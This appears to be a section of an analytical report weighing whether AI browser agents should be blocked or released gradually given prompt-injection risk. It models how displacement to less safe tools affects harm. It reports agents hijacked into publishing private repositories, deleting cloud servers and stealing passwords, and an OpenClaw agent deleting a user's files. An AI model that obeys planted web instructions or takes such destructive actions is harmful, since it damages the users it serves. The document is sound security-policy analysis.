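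In December 2025, analysts at Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. The category includes browser agents. Besides prompt injection, the analysts worried about agents booking the wrong flights and employees telling an agent to complete their security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. They wanted the block to last until companies could manage the risks adequately, and longer for organisations with little tolerance for risk.

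Gartner does not seem to have withdrawn this advice, and SC Media was still citing it in August 2026. But the firm has begun to explain how companies can control such tools. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, two of the three analysts behind the advice co-wrote a guide in February 2026 to secure enterprise browsers, which let a company monitor and restrict what its staff do online. Seraphic Security, which sells such controls, says a Gartner guide, probably the same one, recommends that companies be able to inspect what employees send to an AI and apply policies to it. This fits the original advice, which was to block AI browsers "for now".

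Staged release has fewer defenders than it had in 2025. Anthropic made the main argument for it that August, but has since opened its extension to every paying customer. By late 2026 an adult in the US could get a browser agent from any of the five big developers, free or with a paid plan. OpenAI still applies the idea by gradually expanding what its cloud browser may do, and Anthropic by advising each company to run its own pilot. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, recommends something similar for companies, telling Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and that assessing each AI service would allow "measured adoption".

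The third policy is to release widely and repair weaknesses quickly. OpenAI made the fullest case for it in December 2025. It argued that access to its own models, knowledge of its defences and computing power would help it find attacks before criminals did, and that each fix would make the next attack more expensive. OpenAI has since closed Atlas, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reshuffle, because the agent's work moved to other OpenAI products.

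Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, doubts that fast fixes are enough. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that automated testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". Until developers set clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow, he thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users.

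### The case for waiting

The argument for restricting release has three premises: harm grows with use, some of it is irreversible, and defences improve with time. If all three are true, people who start using an agent later will suffer fewer hijacks, and some of the hijacks they avoid would have done permanent damage.

Harm might grow faster than the number of users, because attackers have more reason to target agents when ten million people have them than when a thousand do. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that attackers can identify an AI browser with a few lines of JavaScript. A hostile site could then show planted instructions to agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

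Several of the harms Zenity demonstrated in August 2026 would be hard or impossible to reverse. According to SC Media, the researchers made the agent in Atlas open a user's private code repositories to the public. They also made Chrome's agent delete rented servers on Amazon's cloud, and used Comet to steal every password in a 1Password account. Making the repositories private again would not erase any copies that strangers had already taken.

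There is good evidence that defences improve, but attackers improve too. If delaying release by a year cut the attack success rate from the 11.2% in Anthropic's pilot to 0.08%, there would be over 99% fewer hijacks in the first year after release. The two rates come from different tests, so the real benefit of waiting might be much smaller.

These premises support a delay but not a permanent ban, because once defences stop improving, further waiting only postpones the remaining harm. The argument also leaves out what people do during the delay.

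### How much displacement a block can tolerate

Suppose *N* people want to use an agent. Each would encounter *h* hostile pages a year, and a successful hijack costs *L* on average. If the agent's attack success rate is *p*₁, the expected yearly loss without a block is

*N* × *h* × *p*₁ × *L*.

Now suppose a block sends a share *d* of these people to another tool, whose attack success rate is *p*₂. The rest do their tasks by hand, so text planted for an agent does not affect them. The expected loss becomes

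*d* × *N* × *h* × *p*₂ × *L*.

The block reduces harm if the second amount is smaller than the first. *N*, *h* and *L* cancel, which leaves the condition

*d* < *p*₁ / *p*₂.

Nobody has published a reliable attack success rate for a typical unguarded tool. The 23.6% rate for Anthropic's extension before Anthropic added new safeguards in August 2025 could serve as a stand-in. With those safeguards, the rate was 11.2%. On these figures, blocking the extension would have reduced harm if fewer than 47% of its users had switched to an unguarded tool. If the extension's rate were 0.08%, a block would reduce harm only if fewer than 0.34% switched.

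The table shows the expected number of hijacks if the original users would have had 100,000 encounters with hostile pages.

| Attack success rate of the blocked agent | No block | Block, 1% switch | Block, 10% switch | Block, 50% switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 11,200 | 236 | 2,360 | 11,800 |
| 0.08% | 80 | 236 | 2,360 | 11,800 |

Blocking the weaker agent remains useful even if many people get around the block. But blocking the safer agent prevents at most 80 hijacks, so the harm from a small amount of switching outweighs the benefit. If the published rates reflect real attacks, this favours restricting an agent early and relaxing the restriction as it gets safer.

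Under the formula, the effect of a block also depends on whose agent is blocked. If the blocked agent is less safe than the alternatives, *p*₁ / *p*₂ is greater than one, and the block reduces harm even if everyone switches. The safest developer therefore reduces harm the least by withholding its agent while less safe ones remain available. Restricting the least safe agent would reduce harm the most, but its developer may be the least likely to do so voluntarily.

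### When the simple formula misleads

The condition assumes that both tools meet equally many hostile pages and that a hijack of either costs the same. Without those assumptions it becomes

*d* < (*p*₁ × *h*₁ × *L*₁) / (*p*₂ × *h*₂ × *L*₂),

where the numbers mark the blocked agent and the alternative. If the alternative can also run commands and delete files on the user's computer, a hijack may cost more. If it costs five times as much, the 47% limit falls to about 9%. If the people who switch keep the tool on a separate computer without valuable accounts, and a hijack costs half as much, the limit rises to 95%.

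The people who switch are also likely to be heavy users. If 10% of users account for half of all encounters with hostile pages and all of them switch, the block has displaced half of the risk. *d* should therefore be measured as a share of encounters rather than of people.

Blocking an agent from certain sites can lead users to switch agents even for tasks the block doesn't cover. Someone who installs a less careful agent to download bank statements may also use it for email and shopping, which the original agent would have handled more safely. A developer that counted only the lost banking tasks would underestimate the harm of the block.

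Comparing rates from different tests can also distort the result. The 11.2% and 23.6% figures come from the same test, but the 0.08% figure comes from a harder one. In that harder test, the same model without added safeguards had an attack success rate of 31.5%, which lowers the limit from 0.34% to 0.25%. But if the alternative used the newer Opus 5 without added safeguards, its rate in that test would be 3.7%, and the limit would be about 2.2%.

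These limits are all low for the newer agent. If its true attack success rate is close to 0.08%, withholding it from everyone would probably do more harm than good unless very few people switched to something weaker.

### OpenClaw and other unapproved tools

The best-known alternative to the big developers' agents is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands and manage files, and it takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that Gartner called OpenClaw's security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default".

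Many people tried OpenClaw anyway. The security company OX Security counted 720,000 downloads a week, according to longform.social, though this overstates the number of users because one person may download it several times. Some users understood the risks. Summer Yue of Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios.

OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence that restrictions on release displace users. When OpenClaw became popular, Perplexity's Comet was already free to everyone and any ChatGPT Plus subscriber with a Mac could use the agent in Atlas, so a shortage of browser agents cannot explain most of the demand. Longform.social attributes OpenClaw's appeal to running locally, working with any language model and being usable through chat apps people already have. If that is right, people are more likely to leave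 a restricted agent because of what it can't do than because they had to wait a few months for it.

Companies have a related problem with tools their staff install without permission. The security company Cyberhaven found at least one Atlas user in 27.7% of organisations, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*. Token Security reported a 22% figure for unauthorised use of OpenClaw, but The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* describes it once as a share of customers and once as a share of deployments.

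Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls Gartner's proposed ban futile because AI browsers have already spread throughout companies. The figures don't show that a ban would be futile. The 27.7% includes every company where at least one employee has installed Atlas, so it would include a company of 10,000 where the other 9,999 employees obeyed a ban. If the employees who evade a ban use the same agent that the company banned, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are roughly equal, and the ban reduces harm unless nearly everyone evades it.

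An employer can also block alternative tools, which a developer cannot do. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports that the Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot banned OpenClaw from their networks, as did Meta in February after an internal incident. Such bans do not cover employees' own devices. Barr expects people to try AI browsers at home and then use them at work, for example on personal laptops or through browsers that synchronise between devices.

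Customers who give agents their bank passwords may be another case of displacement. Some of the customers whom banks found doing this in October 2026 might have used an approved connection if their bank had offered one. But nobody has published a count of people who shared a password because a safer route was closed, so we can't tell whether *d* is closer to 0.1% or 20%. At today's lowest attack success rates, whether a block helps depends on which it is.

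### Lost help and lost lessons

Even when blocking a browser agent doesn't push users to another tool, it still takes away useful help. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) credits autonomous agents with "real productivity benefits" while warning of serious risks. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* argues that security fears are stalling companies' adoption of browser agents and leaving the promised productivity gains unrealised. Neither document quantifies these benefits.

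In an invented example, an agent saves its user one hour a month, worth $20, or $240 a year. The table shows the average loss per hijack at which the expected harm would equal this benefit.

| Hostile pages per user per year | Break-even loss at 11.2% | Break-even loss at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $21,429 | $3 million |
| 12 | $179 | $25,000 |

The disagreement between the Washington researchers and the developers depends partly on how often agents encounter hostile pages. If such pages are rare, withholding the agent from everyone is hard to justify on these numbers, even at 11.2%. If an agent encounters one every month, the early version's risks outweighed its benefits for almost anyone with a saved credit card.

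The averages also don't show how much potential losses vary between users, and some of the harm falls on people other than the users. Both are reasons to restrict only the riskiest accounts and actions rather than withhold the whole product.

Restricting release might also slow down improvements to defences, since real users encounter attacks that testers did not think of. OpenAI's automated attacker weakens this objection, because it could help harden a product before it has any customers. A developer that withheld its agent would still miss techniques that real attackers use, but could learn some of them from a pilot or from attacks on rivals' agents.

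### Whether a voluntary limit survives competition

Roesner told the University of Washington that companies were releasing AI browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". The timing of releases in late 2025 is consistent with this. Anthropic opened its pilot to all Max subscribers about five weeks after OpenAI launched Atlas, and to its other paying customers within another month. But Anthropic had also published better test results, so competition may not have been the reason.

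Companies have kept limits in place for several months. Meta held Muse back from April to September 2026, when rivals already had agents on the market, and Muse still had more than 10 million downloads by November. Anthropic's block on financial sites probably lasted at least nine months. A narrow limit may be easier to keep than a general delay, because most customers can still find some use for the product.

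A developer is unlikely to keep its agent off the market for years while others sell theirs. It would lose customers and revenue, and if those customers moved to a weaker agent, withholding its own would not reduce harm. An agreement among the big developers would remove most of the substitutes at once, although OpenClaw would remain available.

### Disclosure, liability and regulation

Better disclosure would help people who leave a restricted agent choose a safe replacement, which would lower *p*₂. Even a large company has trouble comparing products. Gartner suggested that companies assess the AI service behind a browser before allowing it, but Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that this is "extremely challenging" because developers don't let customers audit their models. Results from a common independent test would be more useful. Careful developers would also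 benefit, because customers could see what they were getting in return for the restrictions.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to wait until their agents were safer. Suppose developers had to cover all losses from hijacks, each hijack cost $1,000, and each user's agent met 0.1 hostile pages a year. With ten million users, a developer would pay $112 million a year if 11.2% of attacks succeeded and $800,000 if 0.08% did. It could still release early if it thought the revenue justified the payments. Liability would work less well for OpenClaw, because an open-source project may have no company behind it that could pay.

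Regulation could bind all developers at once, so that none would lose customers by being careful. A maximum attack success rate on a common test would remove the worst agents first, and under the displacement formula, restriction is most beneficial for those agents. Regulators would have to keep updating the test, as developers do.

Governments can also restrict where people use agents. Adversa AI reports that China's industry ministry barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while China subsidised it for private companies. This policy could make sense if a hijacked agent in a bank would do far more damage than one in a small business. Employers in barred sectors can enforce the rule on their own computers, which makes displacement easier to control than among the general public.

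### Paying for harm instead of preventing it

Compensation can protect users from some of a released agent's failures. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reports that Muse can pay through Stripe's Link and that Meta says it is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. If Muse bought a watch from a fake shop, a refund could return the user's money, but the fraud would still have happened and someone else would bear the loss.

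How much Link's purchase protection helps a user whose agent is hijacked depends on whether Link treats the agent's purchase as the user's own decision. Banks and their customers already have similar disagreements over other payments. A clear promise to cover purchases made by hijacked agents would be worth more to users than general purchase protection, and it would give whoever paid the refunds a reason to look for fraudulent orders.

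When users have alternatives, compensating them for losses has an advantage over restricting the agent, because it gives them a reason to stay rather than switch to a less careful agent. But users who expect a refund may be less careful about checking what the agent is buying. Whoever pays the refunds could limit this by leaving users to bear a small part of each loss.

Purchase protection doesn't help a person whose private messages have reached a stranger, and money is a poor remedy for deleted family photos. A developer could therefore let an agent make small, refundable purchases fairly freely and put tighter limits on sharing private files, deleting data and changing passwords.
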